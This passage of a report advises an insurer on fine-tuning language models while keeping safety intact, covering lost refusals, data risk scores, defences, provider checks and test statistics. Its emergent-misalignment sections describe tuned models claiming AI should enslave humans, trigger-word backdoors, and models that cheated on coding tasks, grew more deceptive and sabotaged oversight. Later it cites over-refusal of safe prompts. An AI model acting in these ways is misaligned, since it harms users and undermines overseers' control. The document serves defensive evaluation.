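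Fine-tuning may also make a model more compliant in general. Models refuse some harmless prompts that look harmful, and training a model to answer these may teach it to answer other prompts it would once have refused. Wang and colleagues trained models on such harmless prompts paired with ordinary helpful answers. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 91% of the prompts in one training set and 94% in another. It complied with 69% of a separate list of harmful requests after training on the first set, but only 5% after training on the second. The researchers attribute the gap to whether the model could fit the examples by learning a narrow exception. When it could not, they argue, it became less inclined to refuse in general. They ran each condition only once and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

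This mechanism matters to the insurer because it wants a model that will discuss self-harm. The transcripts that a model wrongly refuses to summarise are harmless prompts that look harmful. A few dozen of them may carry more risk than a thousand summaries of claims for broken wrists, though the experiment used artificial prompts and so does not show how strongly real claims data would affect a model.

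### Finding the riskiest harmless examples

A buyer could in principle look for dangerous examples before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a score for this purpose. They trained one copy of a model to be safer and another to be harmful, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights had moved. They then worked out the update *u* that a single training example would cause and compared it with both directions:

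risk = cos(*u*, harmful direction) − cos(*u*, safe direction)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The full score is the sum of this difference over the model's weight matrices. An example can therefore score high even if it contains no harmful words.

To test the score, the researchers ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, took five sets of 1,000 from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. These are the harmful-response rates on a benchmark of harmful questions:

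| Model and data | Riskiest set | Second | Middle | Fourth | Safest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Across all the models and both versions of the score, the rates were in the predicted order in 10 of 12 tests. A simpler method, which uses an existing safety-scoring model to grade each example, separated the extremes almost as well, with an average gap of 44 percentage points compared with 50. But it put the sets in the right order in only one of six tests.

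Computing the score requires access to a model's weights, so a buyer cannot do it for GPT-5. The buyer could compute the score on an open-weight model and hope that the ranking carries over. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ranked the sets for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family, where the rate fell from 28.9% for the riskiest set to 2.0% for the safest. Scores also carried over between Qwen and Llama. The researchers did not test whether they carry over to a closed model.

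They also found that damage can appear late in fine-tuning. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction, but its safety score at first fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly by then. A buyer who tested the model partway through training could have found little wrong.

### Training on recorded speech

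The insurer might also train an audio model directly on its recorded calls. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three open audio models on harmless spoken questions, then played them 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice. They compared a random quarter of the training data with the quarter whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests and the quarter closest to them in sound, in features such as speaker and intonation.

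| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% |

No single property of the recordings predicted the damage in all three models. For Kimi-Audio, the meaning of the words mattered most. For Qwen2.5-Omni, choosing recordings by similar sound did more damage than choosing them by similar meaning, but choosing by sound left Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts sound into input for its language model. A filter for risky recordings that works on one audio model could therefore fail on another.

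The audio encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so the damage must have arisen downstream of it. In both models that the researchers examined internally, the refusal signal weakened in the later layers. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is thin because defining that signal required examples of compliance, and the model had complied only once before fine-tuning.

Transcribing the calls first does not reliably reduce the risk. When the researchers trained on transcripts of the same selected questions, Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-response rate fell to 2.1%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rose to 16.4%, higher than after training on the audio.

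### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began answering ordinary questions by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving violent or illegal advice.

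They measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same kind of training, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

The researchers used three controls to find the cause. They trained models on secure code, on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code written for a user who had openly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models became broadly misaligned. The third control is the most informative because only the apparent motive changed. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent its training answers imply, which for code with a concealed flaw is an intent to harm the user.

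The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a buyer who tested only refusals would have passed them. They misbehaved more when asked for answers formatted like code, and the researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger word appeared. Ordinary test questions could miss both the effect of formatting and the response to the trigger.

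Other teams have found the effect less consistent than those headline rates suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team picked its eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour, and that a wider set of 48 gave a rate of 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, then compared them on 240 prompts. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size (correlation 0.67). Tests on small open models may therefore underestimate this risk for the much larger models that enterprises rent.

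The subject of the training data mattered too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned by the same measure. This is partly to be expected, because many of the test prompts were also about safety and harm. The medical result is still more relevant to an insurer, whose assistant will talk about injuries and medicines.

The two teams disagree about whether a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues followed one 32-billion-parameter model through training and saw no clear point at which stopping would have kept the skill and avoided the misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding experiment, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. This was not possible in their medical experiment, because the model learned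 the skill and became misaligned at the same time.

### The features behind it

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features, out of about 2.1 million, whose activity changed most after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened those features and observed how the model's behaviour changed.

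Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice could also change how it behaves on other subjects. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Suppose a helpful character gives a particular piece of bad advice 1% of the time and a malicious one gives it 50% of the time. If the model gives the malicious character a weight of 1% and the helpful one the rest, the advice has a probability of about 1.5% and a loss (−log *p*) of 4.2. If the malicious character's weight rises to 50%, the probability rises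 to 25.5% and the loss falls to 1.4. Training therefore favors the shift, which also makes the model more likely to express the malicious character's opinions on everything else.

Evidence from other models supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the rival explanations rest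 on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet say which is right.

### How much bad data it takes

Few companies would train on deliberately bad advice, but many have old records that contain mistakes. The OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the team's behavioural test showed no misalignment. A provider could monitor that feature, but a buyer using a fine-tuning API cannot see it.

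If the insurer trained its assistant on past replies to policyholders, and a quarter of those replies contained wrong medical advice, the danger may be smaller than this result suggests. The wrong answers in these experiments came from another AI model that was told to write them, whereas the employees' errors would be honest mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

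Buyers who use one model to write training examples for another face a different risk. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations such as 666. A buyer who read such a file would find nothing wrong, so they also need to know which model produced it.

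### Whether further training reverses it

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo, at least on the surface. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, the OpenAI team trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

On a wider set of tests, however, some misbehaviour had not fully returned to its original level by the end of training. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The team suggests that training on an unrelated subject mostly suppresses the broader misbehaviour and leaves more of the original lesson in place. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar cases, including three repair methods after which particular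 triggers, some of them harmless prompts, still produced misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how fast the repair is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. When the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed repaired even when they went back to bad advice. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but their result is a reason to distrust any quick repair whose examples also differ in length or style from the data that caused the problem.

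### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Most of this evidence concerns supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, with graders that rewarded incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. The models became misaligned even though their training provided only scores, with no examples of bad answers. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The written reasoning of some tuned models included references to a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

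The insurer's grader would reward correct claim codes, so it resembles these graders only if it makes mistakes or the model learns to exploit it. In a related experiment, the OpenAI team trained models that cheated on real coding problems. The models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. A claims model that was rewarded for inventing plausible explanations for its codes might change in the same way. Those experiments measured malicious and deceptive behaviour, not refusals, so they don't show how training with an accurate claim-code grader would affect a model's refusals.

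### From test scores to harm in use

The closed models in these experiments were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. An insurer that fine-tunes GPT-5 through Microsoft has to extrapolate from these or from open models, most of which have three to fourteen billion parameters. Neither group closely matches GPT-5. Its refusals may be more durable because of how OpenAI trained them, but the results on emergent misalignment suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable.

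The rates in different studies also measure different things. The 2023 experiments counted only the most harmful answers, while Wang and colleagues' compliance rate includes any reply without a refusal phrase, even a useless one. A model that has lost much of its general knowledge may respond to a request to explain a fraud but explain it badly, so two models with a harmful-response rate of 50% can pose quite different dangers.

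Test prompts are also unlike customers' traffic. A benchmark consists entirely of harmful requests, which may be very rare among an insurer's policyholders. The expected number of harmful answers that reach people is roughly

*N* × *q* × *r* × (1 − *f*)

where *N* is the number of requests, *q* the share that are harmful, *r* the model's harmful-response rate on those requests and *f* the share of harmful answers that the filters catch. Suppose the insurer handles a million requests a year, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the filters catch 80% of harmful answers. If fine-tuning raises *r* from 5% to 30%, the expected number rises from one a year to six. If the insurer has also turned off its filters, it rises to 30. The formula leaves out emergent misalignment, which can produce harmful answers to the other 999,900 requests.

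Even then, answering a request the model used to refuse does not always cause harm. Someone who asks for a fraud script may find one elsewhere or never use it. Some of the lost refusals may also have been over-blocking. If a father asks how many painkillers would be dangerous for his son so he can decide how many to keep in the house, a refusal could leave the boy less safe than a careful answer would.

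## Fine-tuning with safeguards intact and testing the result

An insurer that decides to fine-tune a model should test it before training. Otherwise, if the tuned model answers 4% of harmful requests, nobody can tell whether training caused the failures. After this test, the insurer cleans the data, chooses a training method, trains the model, retests it, and releases or rejects it.

### Recording the original model's behaviour

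OpenAI tells buyers to build their tests before they train and to hold back part of their data for the comparison. Microsoft (2026) recommends that buyers get the best results they can from prompting alone, then do a first run on 10 to 100 examples. That many examples can give a first look at how well a model codes claims, but a safety test needs more because the failures it is meant to catch are rare.

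The insurer needs three sets of prompts. The first contains call transcripts with their correct codes and summaries, and the second contains harmful requests, such as a policyholder asking how to fake a back injury. The third contains harmless requests that look harmful, like the father's question about painkillers. Google Cloud recommends keeping the harmful and harmless sets separate so that a buyer can measure both how many harmful requests the system lets through and how many legitimate ones it blocks. XSTest, a widely used public test, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 dangerous counterparts. It has few questions about insurance claims, so the insurer must write some of its own.

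The insurer should run all three sets through the original model with the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), filters and settings that it will use in production. A second run, with the filters set to label content instead of blocking it, shows how much the model's own refusals contribute. The insurer should save the answers as well as the scores, in case it later needs to grade them differently.

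### Cleaning the data

The insurer should remove wrong answers, identifying details and openly harmful material before it trains. Automatic filters can help remove the harmful material, but some work better than others. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 chat summaries mixed with 100 bad examples. When the bad examples were harmful questions with harmful answers, the tuned model answered 98% of harmful test requests. Filtering the data with OpenAI's moderation tool lowered that only to 75%, while filtering it with Meta's Llama Guard lowered it to 7%.

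The ranking of the two filters reversed when the 100 examples gave the model a new, obedient identity without containing anything openly harmful. The harmful-response rate was 75% with no filter, 29% with OpenAI's tool and 53% with Llama Guard. No method that screens examples one at a time can catch every harmful dataset, because the examples may be harmful only in combination.

GradShield, the team's own method, scores each example by its likely effect on the model instead of by its words. It measures how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful prompt with "I" (as in "I can't") than with "Sure", then calculates how much a training step on each example would reduce that difference. After the method removed the highest-scoring examples, the harmful-response rate was 1% in both experiments, and the summaries were about as good as before. Scoring takes about as long as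 one pass through the training data, which adds 25% to the time a typical four-pass job takes. Like the earlier risk score, this one requires the model's weights, so with a fine-tuning API only the provider can calculate it.

### Adding safety examples

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, trained three open-weight models on seven tasks and found that a learning rate ten times higher, which makes each update larger, usually improved accuracy but weakened refusals much more. A buyer who sets the learning rate for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose the more dangerous value. The researchers dispute earlier findings that well-meaning buyers rarely produce a harmful model by training on a narrow task, because they think those studies used low learning rates and models with unusually strong refusals.

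The simplest protection is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, which a buyer can do even through an API. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The DataRx experiments show how much depends on which examples the buyer adds. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after training on medical exam questions, with one safety example for every hundred questions:

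| Safety examples added | Harmful-response rate | Medical exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 62.4% |
| BeaverTails, random choice | 78.4% | 61.9% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx choice | 11.6% | 61.4% |
| Aegis, random choice | 3.3% | 62.7% |
| Aegis, DataRx choice | 0.8% | 61.4% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are both public safety datasets, yet random examples from BeaverTails made the model five times more harmful than using no safety examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy entries. Anyone who downloads such a dataset should read a sample before using it. Exam accuracy barely moved in any of these runs, so a buyer could not have detected the problem from those scores.

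DataRx selects training examples that fill gaps in the model's existing refusals. For each harmful prompt, it uses the model's internal activity to compare the model's own answer with the safe answer in the dataset, and picks the examples where the safe answer shows a much stronger refusal signal. A buyer without access to the weights can roughly approximate this by running the prompts through the model and keeping those it answers unsafely. In a preliminary test on three models, such examples worked better than prompts the model already refused.

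Too many refusals in the training data cause over-blocking. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding more general examples. General examples fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the training mix, and wrongful refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion of general examples fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis, so the developers had to add more examples of good answers to such questions. An insurer that adds refusals about self-harm could easily create the same problem.

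Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one makes the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the harmless prompts imitated the style of jailbreaks. An eight-billion-parameter model trained only on the hardest harmful prompts and a comparison model trained on random ones refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless prompts. With the paired prompts added, they refused 14–17%. But the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% for the first model and from 3.1% to 7.9% for the second.

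The wording of the safe answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer wrongful refusals when the examples gave only the reasons for declining than when they included a stock refusal, with both 256 and 2,048 safety examples. This fits the earlier finding that replies written for each prompt survive later training better than fixed apologies. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that each added safety example helps less, while wrongful refusals keep rising. For the insurer, a small set of answers that give reasons and cover the model's weaknesses is a better start than thousands of identical refusals.

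### Limiting or repairing changes to the weights

A company that has the weights can also restrict what fine-tuning changes. SafeLoRA, a 2024 method, first subtracts the raw model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights in each layer. The difference, *V* = *W*(safe) − *W*(raw), gives the directions in which safety training moved the weights. SafeLoRA then projects the layer's fine-tuning update, Δ*W*, onto those directions to get *C*Δ*W*, where *C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖. If the cosine between Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W* is below a chosen threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

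SafeMERGE uses the same check to repair a model after training. Where a layer fails, it blends the task update with the update from a second copy of the model trained only on safe answers:

new update = *α* × task update + (1 − *α*) × safe update

At *α* = 0.7, for example, the repaired layer gets 70% of its update from the task.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, compared both methods with mixed-in safety examples on telecommunications questions. They tested for harm with a general set of requests and with 125 prompts that experts had written about attacks on phone networks. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the largest dataset, they found:

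| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful responses, general | Harmful responses, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no protection | 47.6% | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 47.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 46.7% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 47.3% | 8.7% | 5.2% |

All three methods undid most of the damage while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Djuhera and colleagues searched for the settings that best balanced safety and accuracy, so a buyer who tries only one setting may get worse results.

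SafeLoRA looks less dependable in Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, compared it with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks, choosing the most accurate version of each. Four of the sixteen comparisons show how far the results varied:

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
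|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made both of these models less accurate and more harmful on the science questions. On maths, it halved Llama's harmful responses with almost no loss of accuracy, and it made the smaller Qwen model more accurate and less harmful. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a protective method will work on its own model.

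These methods also did little against deliberately harmful data, so cleaning the data has to come first. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with openly harmful examples, the rate was 99% with SafeLoRA, 93% with safety examples mixed in and 98% with no defence.

Another option is to protect only the opening words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a training penalty that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to the original model's and leaves later tokens freer to change. The penalty suits tasks such as the insurer's summaries, because most of their value comes after the opening words. However, neither the telecom study nor GradShield compared it with other methods. A buyer also needs control of the training loss to use it.

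### Keeping safety instructions at use time

A buyer can also write safety instructions into the system prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends leaving them out during fine-tuning and adding them when the model is deployed. In its experiments, using the same prompt format at both stages badly weakened refusals. In some cases, training with the recommended safety prompt left the model less safe than never using it, possibly because this teaches the model to answer directly despite the prompt.

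This advice conflicts with OpenAI's, which is to make training examples as close as possible to what the model will see in use. To choose between them, the insurer could train one version with the safety instructions and one without, then test both with the instructions present. Google Cloud warns that safety instructions can make a model too cautious on borderline topics, and that complex ones sometimes lower the overall quality of its answers.

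### Training

Microsoft advises changing one setting at a time, so the buyer can trace any improvement or loss to its cause. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it also tells buyers to read the model's answers during training, because the score can rise while the answers get worse. Part of a grader's score can be based on safety, which would restore something like the safety term that the insurer's claim-code grader lacks.

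The buyer should save several versions of the model during training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that refusals generally weakened in the first one or two passes through the data and then partly recovered, but in the earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B there was a sharp loss late in training. OpenAI keeps only the versions from the last three passes. The buyer has to test the exact version it wants to release, since even identical settings can give very different results. When Hu and colleagues filtered the obedient-identity data with Llama Guard and repeated the training with five random seeds, the harmful-response rate averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

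### What the providers check

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks training data and finished models for the same four kinds of content that its filters cover. The training job fails if the data exceeds a set severity level, and the customer cannot deploy a model that produces harmful content above an "acceptable rate". Microsoft names the categories that caused the failure and does not charge for the failed run, but it gives no figure for either limit.

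Customers cannot change these limits, even with permission to loosen the ordinary content filters. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that her organisation had approval to modify its filters, but its training job failed because the check flagged 70 cases of violence in the data. She could not remove them because the model was meant to classify such material. She asked on Microsoft's support forum whether her approval could extend to training, and got no answer there. Microsoft's description covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a company approved to train GPT-5 should ask which limits apply to that model.

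OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It tells the buyer which categories failed but does not publish the pass marks. One category covers instructions for self-harm, another covers statements by people who intend it, and a third covers any depiction of death or injury. The insurer's model has to write about the subjects in the last two categories, so it might fail because of answers the insurer needs.

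The results can also be hard to predict. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that an old dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model now produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another developer had run every training example through OpenAI's public moderation tool without a warning, but OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe. A buyer with a launch date should allow time for a failed job.

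Google's *Safety tuning* recommends that buyers start from a version of the model that Google has already trained to follow instructions, which carries over some basic safety training, and add examples that pair risky requests with the desired safe answers. An insurer that tunes Gemini should ask Google what checks it runs on the tuning job and what result would stop a deployment.

A model passes Microsoft's or OpenAI's check if it stays under an unpublished limit on the provider's own test. Neither check measures over-blocking, and OpenAI tells buyers to run their own evaluations as well.

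### Retesting the tuned model

The insurer now repeats its baseline tests on the tuned model, with the same prompts, settings and judge. Most teams use another AI model as the judge, which can produce misleading scores when fine-tuning has narrowed the tuned model's range of answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen 4B on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of those letters as unsafe, and the model's measured harmful-response rate rose from 27% to 49%. A model trained to return claim codes could fail the test with equally harmless answers, so a person should read a sample of them before the team relies on the score.

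The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one benchmark and more on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting some safety prompts in the format of the task. For the insurer, that means hiding a harmful request inside a call transcript, because its model will process thousands of transcripts and few standalone questions.

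### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the tuned model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent harmful prompts. If its true harmful-response rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

so the perfect score is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. On a public service that receives 5,000 similar requests a month, a rate of 1% would mean about 50 harmful answers a month. The insurer described earlier, with about 100 harmful requests a year, would expect at most about one a year.

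Showing that training has made a model worse takes more prompts. Let *p*₁ be the original rate, *p*₂ the new one and *m* their average. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, the insurer would need about 590 prompts per model. It would then expect about 12 harmful answers before training and 30 after. With only 300 prompts per model, it would miss the rise about half the time.

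The formula assumes a separate sample of prompts for each model. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed to about 260 in the best case, where the tuned model fails on every prompt the original failed on and some others. The insurer can't know in advance how much the failures will overlap, so 590 is the safer number to plan for.

### Why real traffic may do worse

Test prompts are rarely independent. If the insurer writes 30 harmful requests and rewords each one ten times, a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of wordings and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *k* = 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 prompts count as about 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. The bound would rise further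 if the judge missed a fifth of harmful answers.

People also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Real requests may come in ways the test didn't cover, such as in another language, at the end of a long conversation or inside a document. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* describes attacks that almost never worked on the original model but often worked after fine-tuning on maths problems, even when the training data included safety examples.

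Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 prompts. If the insurer trains and tests ten such models, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. The insurer should keep a reserve set of prompts that it uses only once, on the version it intends to release.

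### Releasing or rejecting the model

The insurer should set its limits before it sees the results. It might require coding accuracy at least five points above the prompted original model, an upper bound of at most 1% on the rate of harmful answers to its own prompts, and no increase in wrongful refusals. Finding no statistically significant rise in harm is not enough by itself, because a small test may have missed a real rise.

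Hu and colleagues describe a procedure that a provider could automate. The provider trains on all the data and releases the model if it passes a safety test. If the model fails, the provider removes the riskiest examples, retrains from the original model and tests both safety and task performance. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the provider rejects the job. Most honest buyers would notice no difference. In an extreme test where 90% of the data was harmful, two rounds of filtering still left a harmful-response rate of 25%, so a sensible safety limit would require more filtering or a rejection.

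If the tuned model fails, the insurer can go back to the original model with a better prompt, an option the provider's procedure doesn't include. The baseline results show how much accuracy the insurer would give up.

### Errors to look for in a test report

A reviewer at the insurer or the provider should first check whether the team tested anything besides task quality. Testing only task quality can hide a loss of refusals, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also warns. The task test may also not be sensitive enough. *CSULoRA* (2026) found that common measures of summaries and general answers gave original and tuned models similar scores. If a test can't detect any benefit from training, the buyer has no reason to accept even a small loss of safety.

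Another common error is testing through a bare developer interface, without the deployed system prompt. The safety instructions in that prompt may help keep the model's refusals working, or the insurer's instruction to "always return a claim code" may discourage the model from refusing. The test would miss both effects. The report should record the exact prompt, filter settings and model version, which may also be needed later as legal evidence.

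Some teams reuse the base model's safety report after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model can be much less safe than the base model. Djuhera and colleagues tested two published telecom models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma. The developers of these models had trained them on a large body of technical text and then on instructions with no explicit safety examples. The ordinary Llama model gave harmful responses to 12% of a general set of harmful requests, and the telecom version to 78%. For Gemma, the figures were 7% and 78%.

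The reviewer should also look for a measure of over-blocking. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Its average rate of unsafe answers on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. An insurer's assistant that refused safe questions at that rate would turn away most of the worried parents it was supposed to help.

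### When the base model changes

When a provider retires the base model, the insurer has to start again with a new baseline. It can reuse its transcripts and test prompts, but the safety examples that filled gaps in the old model may be useless or harmful in the new one. A protective setting may not carry over either, as the contrast between Llama and Qwen suggests. The insurer should also check whether the new model can do the task from a prompt alone.

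Smaller changes also need a retest, because a new system prompt, filter setting or source of retrieved documents can alter the answers even when the weights stay the same. The insurer can run a short set of prompts after each one and keep the full test for a new model or a new round of training.

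## Setting content filters

A buyer can change a content filter in a few minutes, without training data or a new model. The insurer wants a looser self-harm filter so that its claims handlers can summarise calls about overdoses and cuts. Handlers easily notice over-blocking because they get an error instead of a summary, but harmful answers that pass a looser filter are harder to notice because they trigger no error message.

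### How a score becomes a decision

A typical content filter scores each text for harmfulness and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. No threshold completely separates legitimate texts from harmful ones, because their scores overlap. For example, the note "patient denies suicidal thoughts" may score higher than a politely worded request for a method of suicide. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more harmful texts but also more legitimate ones.

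The insurer described earlier handles a million requests a year, of which about 100 are harmful. With invented error rates, three thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1 might give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 100,000 (10%) | about 1,050 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20,000 (2%) | about 235 |
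| 0.8 | 40 | 2,000 (0.2%) | about 33 |

Harmful requests are so rare here that most blocked requests are legitimate, even at the loosest setting. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids blocking 18,000 legitimate requests but lets 25 more harmful ones reach the model.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a legitimate request and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that the text is harmful, blocking is the cheaper choice on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives a threshold of

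*p* = *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If letting harmful content through is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking harmless content, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. An insurer has good reason to use a looser filter for its staff than for the public, because a trained claims handler can discard a bad summary, while a distressed policyholder may act on a bad answer.

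### Microsoft's settings

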